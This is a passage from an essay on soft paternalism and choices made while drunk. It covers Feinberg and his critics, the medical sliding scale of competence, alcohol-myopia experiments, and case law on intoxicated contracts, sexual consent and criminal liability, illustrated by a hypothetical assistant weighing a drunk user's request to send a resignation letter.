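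The presumption permits others to step in and inquire, and it must be rebuttable. Feinberg doesn't want Doe to have to prove that he is calm and competent, a requirement Feinberg calls a dubious compliment to Doe's autonomy. He imagines a tribunal that gathers the facts itself and asks only whether the choice is really Doe's. The tribunal may demand stronger evidence than usual when the harm is grave, but Doe's choice need not be more voluntary than another person's choice to take the same risk.

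Very few kinds of act support such a presumption. According to Feinberg, even suicide does not, because people attempt it from such different motives that the intention alone is not reliable evidence of whether the choice is voluntary. When others may detain someone who intends suicide, it is because the harm would be grave and final. People resign from jobs every day for good reasons, so the woman's wish to resign creates no presumption against her.

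If a drunk or upset person does something patently self-damaging that most calm people would not do, Feinberg thinks there are statistical grounds for inferring that he would act differently when sober. How far this inference applies to a resignation letter written while drunk depends on how often people stand by such letters once sober. Feinberg gives no figures even for his own examples, and common sense is a much better guide to whether people want to swallow arsenic than to whether they want to leave their jobs.

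Feinberg also guards against a circular argument. In his example, Dr Doe warns a patient, Mr Roe, that the drug he has asked for will harm him, and Roe replies that he wants to harm himself. The reply is strange enough to justify looking into Roe's state of mind, but others may not infer that he is sick from the choice itself and then use that sickness to call the choice nonvoluntary. They need separate evidence of illness, severe depression or agitation. If they find none, and nobody else's interests are at stake, Feinberg would let Roe have his way.

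### The sliding scale in medicine

Bioethicists proposed a similar scale for patients at about the same time. James Drane argued in *The Many Faces of Competency* (1985) that the test of a patient's competence should become stricter as her decision becomes more dangerous. To accept a safe and effective treatment for a serious illness, she need only be aware of her situation. To refuse it, she must appreciate what refusal will mean for her and be able to give reasons that fit her own beliefs. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a scale of this sort in *Deciding for Others* (1989).

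On their version of the sliding scale, a feverish patient in severe pain who needs her appendix removed may be competent to agree to the operation but not to refuse it, although she has the same information and powers of reasoning either way. Many readers find this hard to accept. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert objected in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990) that competence is an ability, and that whether a patient has the ability to make a decision should not depend on what she decides. In their view, doctors who override a dangerous refusal should admit that they are overriding a competent patient because her choice is seriously irrational.

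To accept the operation properly, the patient has to understand what will happen without it, just as she would to refuse it, so one can't reply that this makes refusing the harder task. A better reply is that doctors assess competence to decide whether to let the patient's answer stand. If they wrongly accept her refusal, she may die, whereas if they wrongly accept her agreement, she gets an operation that a sensible surrogate would have chosen for her anyway.

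This reply explains why doctors should take more care over a refusal, but not why the patient's competence should change. The oddity largely disappears if what varies is how sure the doctors must be. The patient is either competent or not, whichever way she answers. Her doctors can accept her agreement without being certain that she is competent, but they need more confidence before accepting her refusal. Feinberg comes close to this idea when he says that a grave risk may call for stricter evidence without a higher standard of voluntariness.

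The same asymmetry would arise between the woman and her assistant. Suppose it asks whether to hold the letter until nine. If she types "fine, nine", it will wait, and nobody will ask whether she was sober enough to agree. But if she types "no, send it now", the six glasses seem important. A plausible explanation is that the assistant needs less assurance to wait than to send, since a letter it holds can still go out at nine. It would be stranger to say that she can agree to a delay but can't refuse one.

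Being more certain about her condition would not always help. If she tells the assistant she is drunk, it still does not know whether drinking caused her decision. The assistant might be able to tell from the March draft, but not from a breath test.

### Whether the moving standard hides hard paternalism

A standard of voluntariness that rises with the danger lets someone who disapproves of a choice call it insufficiently voluntary and never admit to overriding anyone. In *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), Thaddeus Pope accused Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. He repeated the charge in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005) and called for openness about the real grounds for such restrictions. In the 2002 work, he also quotes a writer named Silver, who says that we can either deny that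 a competent person's wishes deserve respect or redefine competence so that even autonomous people count as incompetent.

Feinberg anticipates the objection and answers it on page 119. A soft paternalist tries to spare people harms and dangers that they did not really choose. The more harm is at stake, the more it matters to confirm that they chose it, so dangerous choices should face a stricter check. Feinberg allows the size of the risk to raise the standard, but not an outsider's opinion that the goal is not worth the risk, because using that opinion would replace the chooser's values with other people's.

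He treats ignorance of a safer alternative differently. If a man takes a dangerous route because he doesn't know about an equally good safe one, his choice is less voluntary than it looked, and others should tell him about the safe route. If he still prefers the dangerous one, they must let him take it, unless his preference is so bizarre that it suggests a general loss of reason.

Comparing two equally risky choices can show whether an assistant is judging a person's goals instead of how voluntary her choice is. Suppose a woman is equally drunk on two nights and asks her assistant to send a letter resigning from the same job, once to nurse her sick father and once to become a street magician. The risk to her salary is the same, so the assistant should require the same degree of voluntariness both times. If it sends the first letter but holds back the second, it has judged her goals. If no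 amount of sobriety and information would ever satisfy it, it has also adopted hard paternalism.

Feinberg mostly keeps to his own rule. He declines to call riding a motorcycle without a helmet nonvoluntary, although this would have given him an easy defence of helmet laws. A person can be "quite voluntarily unreasonable", he writes, and a careless rider has a right to act on his own preferences unless there is separate evidence of impairment. Arneson, who rejects Feinberg's position, credits him with not adjusting the notion of voluntariness to escape awkward cases.

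The weak point is the notion of harm. Before the assistant can judge how grave a risk is, it has to decide what counts as a loss, and the woman may want to leave her job. Feinberg admits that the word "harm" can conceal a value judgment. He imagines a mystic who regards physical health as a distraction and doesn't mind that his trances damage his liver. Most people want a healthy liver, but they differ much more about their jobs, so an assistant that automatically treats a resignation as a grave harm is making a value judgment of its own. Pope's complaint has some force here, though the remedy is to find out what the woman values, which Feinberg's theory requires anyway.

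Pope reports that Feinberg later conceded, in the 1988 final volume of the series that includes *Harm to Self*, that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for interfering, though rarely if ever a strong enough one. Feinberg thought the concession trivial, but Pope thinks it significant because it replaces an absolute bar on hard paternalism with a weighing of reasons. Russ Shafer-Landau similarly writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg's case once convinced him but that he is now less sure.

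### How much the line can bear

Arneson's own objection would hold even if everyone applied the voluntariness standard honestly. A soft paternalist must leave alone a choice that is barely voluntary enough and may block one that falls just short, however similar the two are. Arneson doubts that voluntariness can matter so much. People with poor judgment can repeatedly make voluntary choices that ruin their lives, and he suspects that a rule against helping them mainly benefits those who choose well. Raising the standard until all their bad choices counted as insufficiently voluntary would leave little of the self-determination that soft paternalists claim to defend.

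Arneson also notes that Feinberg's view can be challenged from the opposite direction. Feinberg compares people with nations, which stay sovereign even when they base their policies on dreams and delusions. By that comparison, a competent woman's letter might deserve deference however much she had drunk. Arneson doesn't endorse this view, though he had earlier defended something close to it, and he thinks Feinberg dismisses it too quickly.

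Arneson's hardest case is a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as losing a romantic partner or a job he coveted. The man is neither ill nor deceived, and he knows that he would get over it if he lived. Arneson stipulates that the choice is voluntary enough and concludes that Feinberg would have to respect it, which he thinks is badly wrong. In reality the stipulation would be very hard to satisfy. The man's mood is one of the temporary distortions on Feinberg's list, his death would be irrevocable, and anyone who met him would have strong grounds, under soft paternalism, for keeping him safe until the mood passed. The objection still applies to someone who remains calm and informed and wants to die for a reason that others find frivolous.

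In *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005), William Edmundson replies on Feinberg's behalf that Arneson plays down the drawbacks of hard paternalism. To justify it, Arneson has to assess people's interests against an ideal of how they ought to live. Edmundson considers this a serious drawback, though perhaps one worth accepting.

For passing states, the line usually matters less than Arneson suggests. If the woman's choice falls just short of it, the soft paternalist waits a few hours and then does as she says, so a small difference in voluntariness produces a small difference in treatment. This is no longer true when waiting has serious consequences of its own. Suppose another firm has offered her a post if she resigns before midnight, and at 11.40 she is drunk and asks the assistant to send the letter. If the assistant holds it until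 morning, she will miss the deadline, and the assistant will have made the decision for her.

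## What alcohol does to choice

Feinberg lists alcohol among the mind-numbing drugs that temporarily distort a person's judgment. Experiments suggest that it affects some decisions more than others, and that its effect also depends on what the drinker is thinking about at the time. The woman's order for noodles therefore need not be as suspect as her letter.

### Alcohol myopia

In 1990, the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed an influential account they called alcohol myopia. Drinking reduces how much information a person can process at once, so they attend mostly to whatever is most salient and neglect anything that takes effort to bring to mind. The salient thing may be in front of them or, as *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* (2014) points out, a thought already on their mind. On the night of the letter, she is thinking about the row with her manager and not about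 next month's rent. Sober, she might be just as angry, but she would probably think about the rent too.

According to the theory, alcohol changes behaviour only when a person has strong reasons pulling in different directions, which Moss (2016) calls high response conflict. If someone wants noodles and has no reason not to order them, there is no competing reason for alcohol to make them overlook. Steele and Southwick tested this idea in *Alcohol and social behavior I* (1985) by rating how much conflict each published experiment on drinking and social behaviour created. They found that alcohol made people's behaviour more extreme when they were in conflict about what to do.

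According to an older and more familiar theory, alcohol simply releases inhibitions, making drinkers more reckless whatever their circumstances. On the myopia theory, by contrast, a drunk person should be more cautious than a sober one when the most salient consideration is a danger.

### Testing the theory in bars

*Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use* (MacDonald, Fong and colleagues, 2000) tested this prediction in four studies of whether people intended to have unprotected sex. *Safety in a glass?* (Boulware, 2000) describes the part of the research done in five Calgary bars with about 800 people. In one study, patrons had their hands stamped with "AIDS Kills", "Safe Sex" or a smiley face. They took a breath test, read about a sexual encounter and said what they would intend to do in that situation.

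Drunk patrons with the smiley face were more likely than sober people to intend to have unprotected sex, but those with the "AIDS Kills" stamp were half as likely. Together, the four studies showed that drunk people reported riskier intentions than sober people when something encouraged sex. A subtle reminder of the danger made the two groups equally cautious, and a strong one made drunk people more cautious than sober people.

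The patrons reported their intentions on a questionnaire, and people may behave differently in a real situation. The patrons also chose how much to drink, so the drunk and sober ones may have differed in other ways. But such differences can't easily explain why drunk patrons were more reckless than sober ones with one stamp and more cautious with another, and neither can the theory that alcohol simply releases inhibitions.

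A critic could still object that the myopia theory is too flexible, because its defenders can explain any result by saying that whatever the drinkers acted on must have been salient. Davis and colleagues partly answered this objection in *Alcohol's effects on sexual decision making* (2007) by measuring attention directly. They studied 61 people, some of whom drank to a target breath alcohol concentration of 0.10%. The drinkers paid more attention to the attractions of the encounter, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole effect of alcohol on their intentions. Participants' existing beliefs about unprotected sex also influenced what stood out to them.

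*Alcohol increases inattentional blindness when cognitive resources are not consumed* (Harvey, Bayless and Hyams, 2017) gave the theory less support. The researchers asked drinkers in a bar to do a visual task and checked whether they noticed something unexpected. They predicted that drink would narrow attention most when the task was hard, but drunker people missed more when the task was easy. Alcohol does seem to narrow attention, but not always in the conditions the theory predicts.

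### Inhibition, risk and immediate rewards

In a stop-signal task, people respond quickly to prompts but must hold back when a signal appears. Doses of 0.4 to 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight have often made people slower to stop, although the findings are mixed. *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition* reports an experiment with 111 people that also tested whether they could stop an action by their own decision. Men in the alcohol group received 0.55 g/kg and women 0.45 g/kg. Alcohol impaired stopping by choice but not stopping at a signal. If this also holds outside the laboratory, a woman who would not stop herself from sending a letter might still stop if her assistant asked whether she was sure. That inference is tentative, because holding back a keypress is very different from reconsidering a career.

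Other kinds of self-control seem less affected. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself, which may spell a different colour. *Acute alcohol does not impair attentional inhibition* (2021) found that alcohol made people worse at the task overall but no worse at ignoring the misleading word.

The evidence on risk is also mixed. *Does acute alcohol consumption increase risk-taking while gambling?* (Horn, Whelan and Weil, 2022) combined 47 comparisons from 20 articles. The average difference between drinkers and non-drinkers was a negligible 0.03 standard deviations, and larger doses did not produce more risk-taking. But drinkers took somewhat more risks than people given an ordinary soft drink (0.30 standard deviations), and no more than people given a placebo. This suggests that people take more risks partly because they believe they have been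 drinking. Whether the alcohol or the belief is responsible matters to a pharmacologist, but it matters less to someone who receives a drunk person's request, because people who drink at home know that they are drinking.

A recent experiment found a clearer effect. Dora, Sullivan-Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning*, tested 160 regular drinkers, half of whom drank enough vodka and orange juice to reach a breath alcohol concentration of about 0.06%. The participants drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid large wins but lost money overall because of their penalties, while the other two paid smaller wins but made money overall. In the last 60 draws, those who had drunk alcohol chose about eight fewer cards from the profitable decks than those who had not.

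The researchers then used a model of learning to find out why. In simplified form, after each card a player updates what she expects from the deck:

new expectation = old expectation + A × (result − old expectation)

A is the learning rate, which the model estimates separately for wins and losses. Among people in a neutral mood, the average rate for wins was 0.17 without alcohol and 0.32 with it. At those rates, a player who expected nothing from a deck and then won 100 would raise her expectation to 17 if she was sober and to 32 if she had been drinking. The rate for losses hardly changed.

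Dora and colleagues also showed some participants distressing photographs. A bad mood raised the learning rate for wins by about as much as alcohol did, but combining the two did not clearly raise it further. So we can't assume that a woman who is both angry and drunk is twice as impaired as one who is only drunk, though looking at photographs is milder than having a row at work. The people who drank no alcohol knew it, so expectations may explain part of the difference between them and the drinkers. The researchers also acknowledge that there is little evidence that the card game predicts real decisions.

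A few drinks may not make a person more impatient. Psychologists measure impatience by delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. In *Drinking status but not acute alcohol consumption influences delay discounting*, Adams, Attwood and Munafò (2017) gave 96 social drinkers a placebo, 0.4 g/kg or 0.6 g/kg of alcohol, then asked them to choose between £10 now and a larger sum in three months, and to make similar choices about alcohol. Neither dose clearly changed their choices. Heavier drinkers were more impatient than lighter drinkers, whatever they had drunk that day. A request that looks like drunken impatience may therefore reflect the person's settled disposition.

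The rewards in that study were hypothetical, and few people feel much conflict over an imaginary £10. Stronger temptations may give a different result. Newswise describes an experiment in which 23 people were less willing to wait for sex with a condom after 1 g/kg of alcohol than after a placebo, taken in separate sessions. But a similar experiment with men who have sex with men found no significant change in willingness to wait.

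### How well blood alcohol predicts incapacity

Unlike these tasks, the test in *A brief assessment of capacity to consent instrument* measures whether a drunk person understands a decision. Marc Martel, an emergency physician, and his colleagues used its ten questions to check whether 415 intoxicated emergency patients understood a research study well enough to consent to it. The patients' average alcohol concentration was about 0.23%, nearly three times the usual American driving limit of 0.08%. Only 16 patients, or 3.9%, answered every question correctly.

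In Relias Media's *Can Intoxicated Patients Provide Informed Consent for Research?*, Martel says that alcohol concentration predicts who may be fit to take part in the consent process. The patients who passed averaged 182 mg/dL, against 229 for the rest. But 182 is more than twice the driving limit, and a difference in averages does not provide a cut-off for judging one person. The study also enrolled only intoxicated patients, so it cannot show how many sober people in an emergency department would also have missed a question.

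Tolerance makes a single cut-off even harder to defend. A breath test measures how much alcohol is in the body, not how well the person can think, and people who have drunk heavily for years can walk and talk at concentrations that would leave an occasional drinker unconscious. Patients in Martel's study had concentrations from 25 to 500 mg/dL, and the highest could kill someone unused to alcohol.

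A patient who failed this test could still have had the capacity for simpler decisions. After six glasses, the woman with the letter is probably more drunk than most laboratory volunteers and less drunk than the average patient in Martel's study, so neither the laboratory studies nor Martel's closely matches her case.

Of the 287 patients interviewed again when sober at discharge, 63% did not remember completing the questionnaire. Forgetting a decision doesn't prove the person was unable to make it. But if the woman has forgotten tonight by morning, she won't be able to tell anyone what she was thinking when she asked for the letter to be sent.

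### Whether drink reveals what a person really wants

Many people believe that a drunk person says what she really thinks. On this view, politeness and fear keep the woman in her job while she is sober, and the wine lets her admit that she wants to leave. Her assistant would then have more reason to send the letter at 2 a.m. than at nine.

This is partly true. On the myopia theory, alcohol can give more influence to an impulse to resign that she already has. But her reasons for staying may be just as much her own. If the wine has drawn her attention away from them, the letter shows that part of her wants to leave, but not whether she wants to leave on balance.

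The bar study gives another reason to doubt that drink reveals people's true wishes. Drunk patrons reported different intentions depending on which hand stamp they got on their way in, and a stamp is unlikely to change what someone really wants from a sexual partner.

A related belief is that drinking gives people a different personality. *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports* (Winograd, Steinley and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 156 people, who came to a laboratory in groups of three or four friends. About half drank vodka and Sprite, mixed to bring their blood alcohol to about 0.09%, and the rest drank plain Sprite. Each group then solved puzzles and discussed questions on camera. The participants rated their own personalities, and between 5 and 17 trained observers rated each of them from the recordings.

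The drinkers reported that alcohol changed all five of the main personality traits that psychologists measure. They felt more extraverted and emotionally stable, but less conscientious, agreeable and open to experience. The observers reliably saw only the increase in extraversion, and in particular rated the drinkers as more sociable, assertive and active.

Winograd suggests that both sides were partly right, because the drinkers felt real changes that nobody else could see. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think*, the researchers could not rule out that participants were describing how they expected to be when drunk. Either way, the study gives little support to the idea that moderate drunkenness turns someone into a different person. It didn't test what people want or decide, and doing puzzles with friends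 for an afternoon gave participants no reason to make a major decision such as resigning from a job. Still, trained observers watching on video missed most of what the drinkers felt, so an assistant that sees only a drinker's typing is unlikely to do better.

### Which requests drink distorts most

The evidence suggests that alcohol impairs a choice most when the person has strong reasons on both sides but only one side is vivid. Resigning after a row, messaging a former partner and posting angrily in public all fit this description. No study here tested these cases, so this is an inference from experiments on decisions about sex and from the theory that best explains their results.

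Alcohol may also harm large plans by changing how people think about their goals. In one experiment, students named an important personal goal, drank either alcohol or a placebo, and wrote down their thoughts about the goal. Those who had drunk alcohol wrote more about why the goal was desirable and less about whether it was feasible. A drunk woman might describe in detail the freedom of leaving her job but never mention how she will pay the rent.

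The most serious case is suicide. In pooled results from seven studies, the odds of a suicide attempt were about seven times higher after drinking than without it. In the four studies that separated light from heavy drinking, the odds were about 37 times higher after heavy drinking, though that estimate is very uncertain (the plausible range is 17 to 80). Some people may drink because they have already decided to attempt suicide, so alcohol may not have caused the whole difference. But the association is strong and a death cannot be undone, so the recipient of a drunk person's message has good reason to treat any sign of suicidal intent in it as urgent.

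Alcohol should hardly change requests that involve little conflict, such as an order for noodles or a taxi. Even some choices between money now and money later seem unaffected by moderate drinking, at least when the money is hypothetical.

Alcohol can also make a person's requests too cautious. Suppose the woman has sensibly decided to accept a better job and has a polite resignation letter ready to send in the morning. At 2 a.m., after six glasses, she reads an article about redundancies and tells the assistant to delete the letter and turn down the offer. An assistant that looked only for recklessness would comply at once, even though fear may have narrowed her attention just as anger did in the original case.

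The assistant's own reply can have a similar effect. If it answers her request to resign with a stark warning about her rent, the warning may become what she notices most. In the studies by MacDonald and colleagues, strong reminders of danger made drunk people more cautious than sober people. The assistant's warning, a cue little stronger than a stamp on the hand, might then lead her to stay in a job that she would have left sober.

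## How the law treats choices and consent given while intoxicated

Courts and legislatures have never settled on one level of drunkenness at which a person's choices stop counting, and the test varies with the purpose. In contract law, much depends on whether the other party could tell how drunk the person was. In rape law, the main question is whether the person could still choose. If a drunk person attacks somebody, the drunkenness may make no legal difference.

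### Bargains made over a bottle

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Under section 16, a person can cancel a contract if she was too drunk either to reasonably understand the nature and consequences of the transaction or to act reasonably in relation to it. The other party must also have had reason to know this, for example from her slurred speech, even if he didn't notice it.

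The inability to act reasonably could cover a woman who knows she is selling her car for the price of a taxi home but is too drunk to hold out for more. However, under a comment on the section, quoted in LibreTexts' *Capacity*, someone who is only partly drunk must show that the other party got them drunk, that they received too little, or that the deal departed from the normal pattern for such deals. If a reasonably competent person might have made the same bargain, it stands, even if neither side has yet performed any of it.

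Judges therefore examine the terms of the bargain as well as the drinker's condition. This works for the sale of a car, which has a market price. It would work badly for the resignation letter, because reasonably competent people resign every day and there is no market price for leaving a job after eleven years.

A well-known American case is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), from the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. In December 1952, W. O. Lucy took a bottle of whiskey into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and offered him $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. Zehmer refused the five dollars Lucy offered to seal the bargain and, by his own account, told him that it was "beer and liquor talking". He testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine", had meant the agreement as a joke and had misspelled the farm's name.

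The court ordered Zehmer to sell to Lucy. Zehmer's lawyers conceded that he had not been too drunk to make a valid contract, and the judges found that he had understood what he was signing. The two men had discussed the sale for about forty minutes, and Zehmer had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign it too. Even if he was secretly joking, the contract was binding because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Lucy evidently thought he was serious, and arranged the next day for his brother to take a half share.

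Zehmer also testified that he had turned down about twenty-five offers for the farm. If true, that would be good evidence of a settled wish to keep it, but Lucy remembered him once accepting $20,000 and then backing out. A friend trying to protect Zehmer from himself would have wanted to know who was right. The court did not need to decide, because contract law also has to protect a buyer who takes a seller at his word.

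### Whether the sober person can confirm the deal

*The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise by Page, gives the test as whether the person was too drunk to understand the transaction at the moment of signing. A habitual drinker who signs while sober is bound. Someone who was too drunk to understand can escape the contract even if she got drunk by choice and the other party played no part in it. Page also cites a Connecticut case in which the judges held that a man who could remember the contract the next day had not been drunk enough to escape it. Memory is doubtful evidence of understanding, though, because a person may clearly remember a bargain she was in no state to weigh.

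A contract signed in that condition is usually voidable, which means that it stands unless the drunk party sets it aside. A void contract never has any legal effect. The difference decided *Matthews v Baxter* (1873), an English case about a man who agreed to buy property at an auction while very drunk. He confirmed the purchase once he was sober, then changed his mind and argued that the contract had been void from the start, which would have left him nothing to confirm. The Court of Exchequer held that the contract was only voidable and that his confirmation bound him.

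A judge quoted in Wharton's *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts* explained this rule by reasoning that a buyer who sobers up can surely tell the seller that he was drunk but means to hold the seller to the deal, so the seller must have a matching right. People can also confirm a deal by their conduct. LibreTexts describes Mervin Hyland, who signed a promissory note in an alcoholic stupor and later paid interest on it while sober. A South Dakota court ruled in 1987 that he had ratified the note and could no longer plead that he had been drunk.

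Someone who makes a deal while drunk can keep or repudiate it once sober, but he must decide soon. This is close to Feinberg's example of the drunk man who agrees to a dangerous proposal and agrees again in the morning. Wharton worried that without a time limit, a shrewd trader would get drunk before every deal, then keep the good ones and repudiate the rest.

Under section 105(2) of the German Civil Code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, by contrast, a declaration of will is invalid if the person makes it while unconscious or in "a transitory disturbance of mental activity". The disturbance has to be severe, and a few drinks are not enough. Where the section applies, the declaration is void whatever the other party knew, so someone who still wants the deal has to make it again when sober. The section is not limited to contracts, so it could also cover a letter of resignation.

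English law protects the other party more than German law does. McKendrick (2022) explains in *Incapacity* that a contract generally binds a mentally incapacitated person unless the other side knew of the incapacity. In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), a man of eighty-three who was of unsound mind sold farmland to a buyer who did not know of his condition and had behaved impeccably. The Privy Council, hearing an appeal from New Zealand, let the sale stand. The English rule thus leaves the loss with the incapable seller rather than with an innocent buyer, who would bear it under the German rule.

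Section 105a of the German Civil Code, which appears in LawEuro's *Capacity to contract*, treats cheap everyday transactions by adults who are incapable of contracting as valid once both sides have performed. However, the Code's definition of that group leaves out people whose disturbance is by its nature temporary. Read literally, the section would cover a small purchase by someone with lasting dementia but not one by someone who was severely drunk for one evening.

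### Taking advantage of a drinker

In *Blomley v Ryan* (1956), the High Court of Australia upheld, by two judges to one, a decision to set aside a contract for the sale of a grazing property called Worrah. The trial judge had set it aside even though he thought the seller, Timothy Ryan, had "something more than a hazy understanding" of what was happening. Ryan was about seventy-eight and several days into a bout of rum drinking when the buyer's father called on him with an agent, who offered him more rum. The next day Ryan signed the contract, which set a price of £25,000, a deposit of £5 and interest below the usual rate.

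A decision can be partly the person's own and partly the result of drinking. Ryan had been thinking about selling for more than a year, and in a letter of February 1952 he had asked £9 an acre, or about £33,000 for some 3,696 acres. The judges found that he sold for £8,000 or £9,000 less than the property was worth. The drinking probably did not produce his wish to sell, but it helps to explain why he accepted such a poor price.

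Justice Fullagar explained that common-law judges had asked whether the drunk party really assented. Courts of equity, which developed separate rules to soften the common law, asked instead whether it would be fair to let the other party enforce the contract. Fullagar thought it dangerous to let people escape contracts merely by proving they had been drinking. But if the other party knew that drink had seriously affected the person's judgment, a court would generally refuse to order the sale and leave that party to claim damages. If the other party had plied the person with drink or unfairly exploited their condition, the court might cancel the contract altogether. Judges therefore have more than two possible answers, which suits a problem of degree.

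Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, adds that someone who knowingly uses another person's drunkenness to get a bargain can be guilty of fraud even if the drinker retained some mental capacity. The treatise's section *Drunkards Bargains Voidable* notes that anyone dealing face to face with an extremely drunk person will almost always notice. But if someone signs an offer while extremely drunk and sends it to a person at a distance, the section says the writer should be bound if the recipient accepts it, and certainly if the recipient acts on it.

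An email sent at 2 a.m. is such a message. A resignation differs from an offer to buy or sell, and employment law has its own approach to resignations given in the heat of the moment. Still, the woman's manager, reading a tidy letter at eight o'clock, would have little reason to suspect that she had drunk six glasses of wine.

### Sexual consent

In England and Wales, under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. The Court of Appeal applied this definition to a case involving alcohol in *R v Bree* (2007). Benjamin Bree and a nineteen-year-old student drank heavily together, then had sex in her flat. She remembered the night only in patches and said she had not consented. He said she had been conscious and willing. The jury convicted him of rape, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the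 trial judge had not properly explained how drink affects the capacity to choose.

According to the court, a complainant who has temporarily lost her capacity to choose because of drink is not consenting. She may lose that capacity well before she becomes unconscious. If she has drunk a great deal but can still choose, and agrees, she has consented. The judges refused to tie capacity to a quantity of alcohol because tolerance varies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) took a similar view of offenders. In a case about a man with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.238%, it held that no established medical rule allows judges to infer substantially diminished self-control from such a figure alone.

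Some American statutes have also required that the person did not get drunk by choice. *Victim Intoxication and Capacity to Consent in Sexual Assault Statutes* (Teravskis et al., 2022) describes how this requirement affected *State v. Khalil*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 2021. In 2017 a woman drank five shots of vodka and took a prescription narcotic. A bouncer turned her away from a Minneapolis bar because she was visibly drunk. Francios Khalil then drove her and a friend to his house, where he said there was a party, but there was none. She testified that she blacked out and woke to find him having sex with her, and that he continued after she told him she didn't want to.

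Minnesota law made it a crime to have sex with a person whom the offender knew, or had reason to know, to be "mentally incapacitated". The statute defined this as lacking the judgment to consent while under the influence of alcohol, a narcotic, an anesthetic "or any other substance administered to that person without the person's agreement". Prosecutors argued that the last phrase did not apply to alcohol, and the trial judge told the jury that people who had got themselves drunk could also be mentally incapacitated. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the phrase applied to every substance on the list. Because nobody had given the woman the vodka without her agreement, she did not meet the definition, and the defendant, Khalil, was entitled to a new trial.

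Assaulting drunk people remained illegal in Minnesota after the ruling because other offences still applied. But the ruling shows that the condition has little to do with choice. The woman said she had refused, and she was no more able to decide about sex than if somebody had spiked her drink.

Within months the legislature added a second definition of "mentally incapacitated". It covers anyone so affected by any substance that they cannot consent, or cannot appreciate, understand or control their conduct. How the substance got into their body no longer matters.

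Teravskis and colleagues then compared the felony statutes of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Under the plain wording of twenty-one, a person counted as incapacitated by drink or drugs only if the intoxication was involuntary. Another twenty-three covered both kinds of intoxication, as did the amended Minnesota law. The remaining six did not define incapacity, but appeal courts there had accepted that either kind could remove the capacity to consent. They describe the involuntary-only group as nearly half, though it comes to 41%. The true figure may have differed slightly because judges sometimes depart from a statute's wording, as Missouri's have done in favour of voluntarily drunk victims. The count describes the law in 2021, and any of these legislatures may since have followed Minnesota.

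The requirement goes back at least to the Model Penal Code of 1962, an influential template for state criminal laws. Its drafters were concerned with men who secretly drugged women to prevent them from resisting. Secret drugging is a separate wrong, and several jurisdictions reasonably punish it more severely, but that does not mean a woman who drank by choice can consent when she is barely aware of what is happening.

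A better reason for caution is fairness to a defendant who could not have known how drunk the other person was. In Colorado, if the victim got drunk voluntarily, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew she could not appraise the nature of her conduct, but they need not prove this if he impaired her himself. In England, a man is not guilty of rape if he reasonably believed that the woman was consenting. Both rules protect a defendant who made an honest and reasonable mistake, without treating the woman as having been able to choose.

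### Police interviews and hospital treatment

Police can usually wait for a drunk suspect to sober up before questioning him. In England and Wales, the police code of practice normally bars officers from interviewing someone who appears too drunk to understand the significance of the questions and his answers. A senior officer can authorise an urgent interview, for example to prevent harm to other people, but it must stop once the police have what they need to avert the danger. American law gives drunk suspects less protection. In *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), a case about a mentally ill man, the Supreme Court held that a confession is involuntary under the Constitution only if officials coerced it, so drunkenness alone rarely makes a statement inadmissible. A suspect's waiver of his right to silence must still be knowing and intelligent.

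Doctors often have little time to wait for a patient to sober up. Suppose a drunk man arrives at an English hospital with a head wound and wants to go home. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, staff must take reasonable steps to find out whether he can make this decision now. If they reasonably believe that he can't, they may treat him in his best interests, and may restrain him if that is necessary and proportionate to the harm he risks. They can perhaps delay stitches until he is sober, but a suspected bleed inside the skull is too urgent to wait. In *Re T* (1992), a Court of Appeal case about a woman who refused a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said that doctors should ask whether a patient's capacity was commensurate with the gravity of the decision. His test closely resembles the sliding scale that bioethicists proposed.

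Other legal systems give doctors less power to hold a drunk patient. In *Kowalski v. St. Francis Hospital* (2013), a man with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.369% went to a New York hospital for help with detoxification, then walked out. A car hit him an hour or two later. Without saying that he had been fit to decide, New York's highest court ruled that the hospital had no duty to stop him, because it had no legal right to detain a patient who had come voluntarily.

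### Guilty of a crime but unable to consent

Intoxication is a much weaker excuse for crime. Robert Majewski had taken drugs and alcohol before he attacked people in an English pub and the police officers who responded. He said he had not known what he was doing, but the House of Lords upheld his convictions in *DPP v Majewski* (1976). Voluntary intoxication is no defence to crimes of basic intent, such as assault, for which recklessness is enough. It can help a defendant charged with a crime of specific intent, such as murder, if it shows that he never formed the intention.

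In 1992, police in Montana found James Egelhoff drunk in the back of a car with two men shot dead in the front. More than an hour later, his blood alcohol concentration was still 0.36%. He argued that he had been too drunk to kill anyone purposely or knowingly, but a state statute barred the jury from considering his voluntary drunkenness when it assessed his state of mind. In *Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996), the US Supreme Court upheld the statute by five votes to four.

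Suppose two people drink the same amount at a party. One punches a stranger and is guilty of assault. The other agrees to sex, and a court finds that she was too drunk to consent. The law seems to treat the first as a responsible adult and the second as a child.

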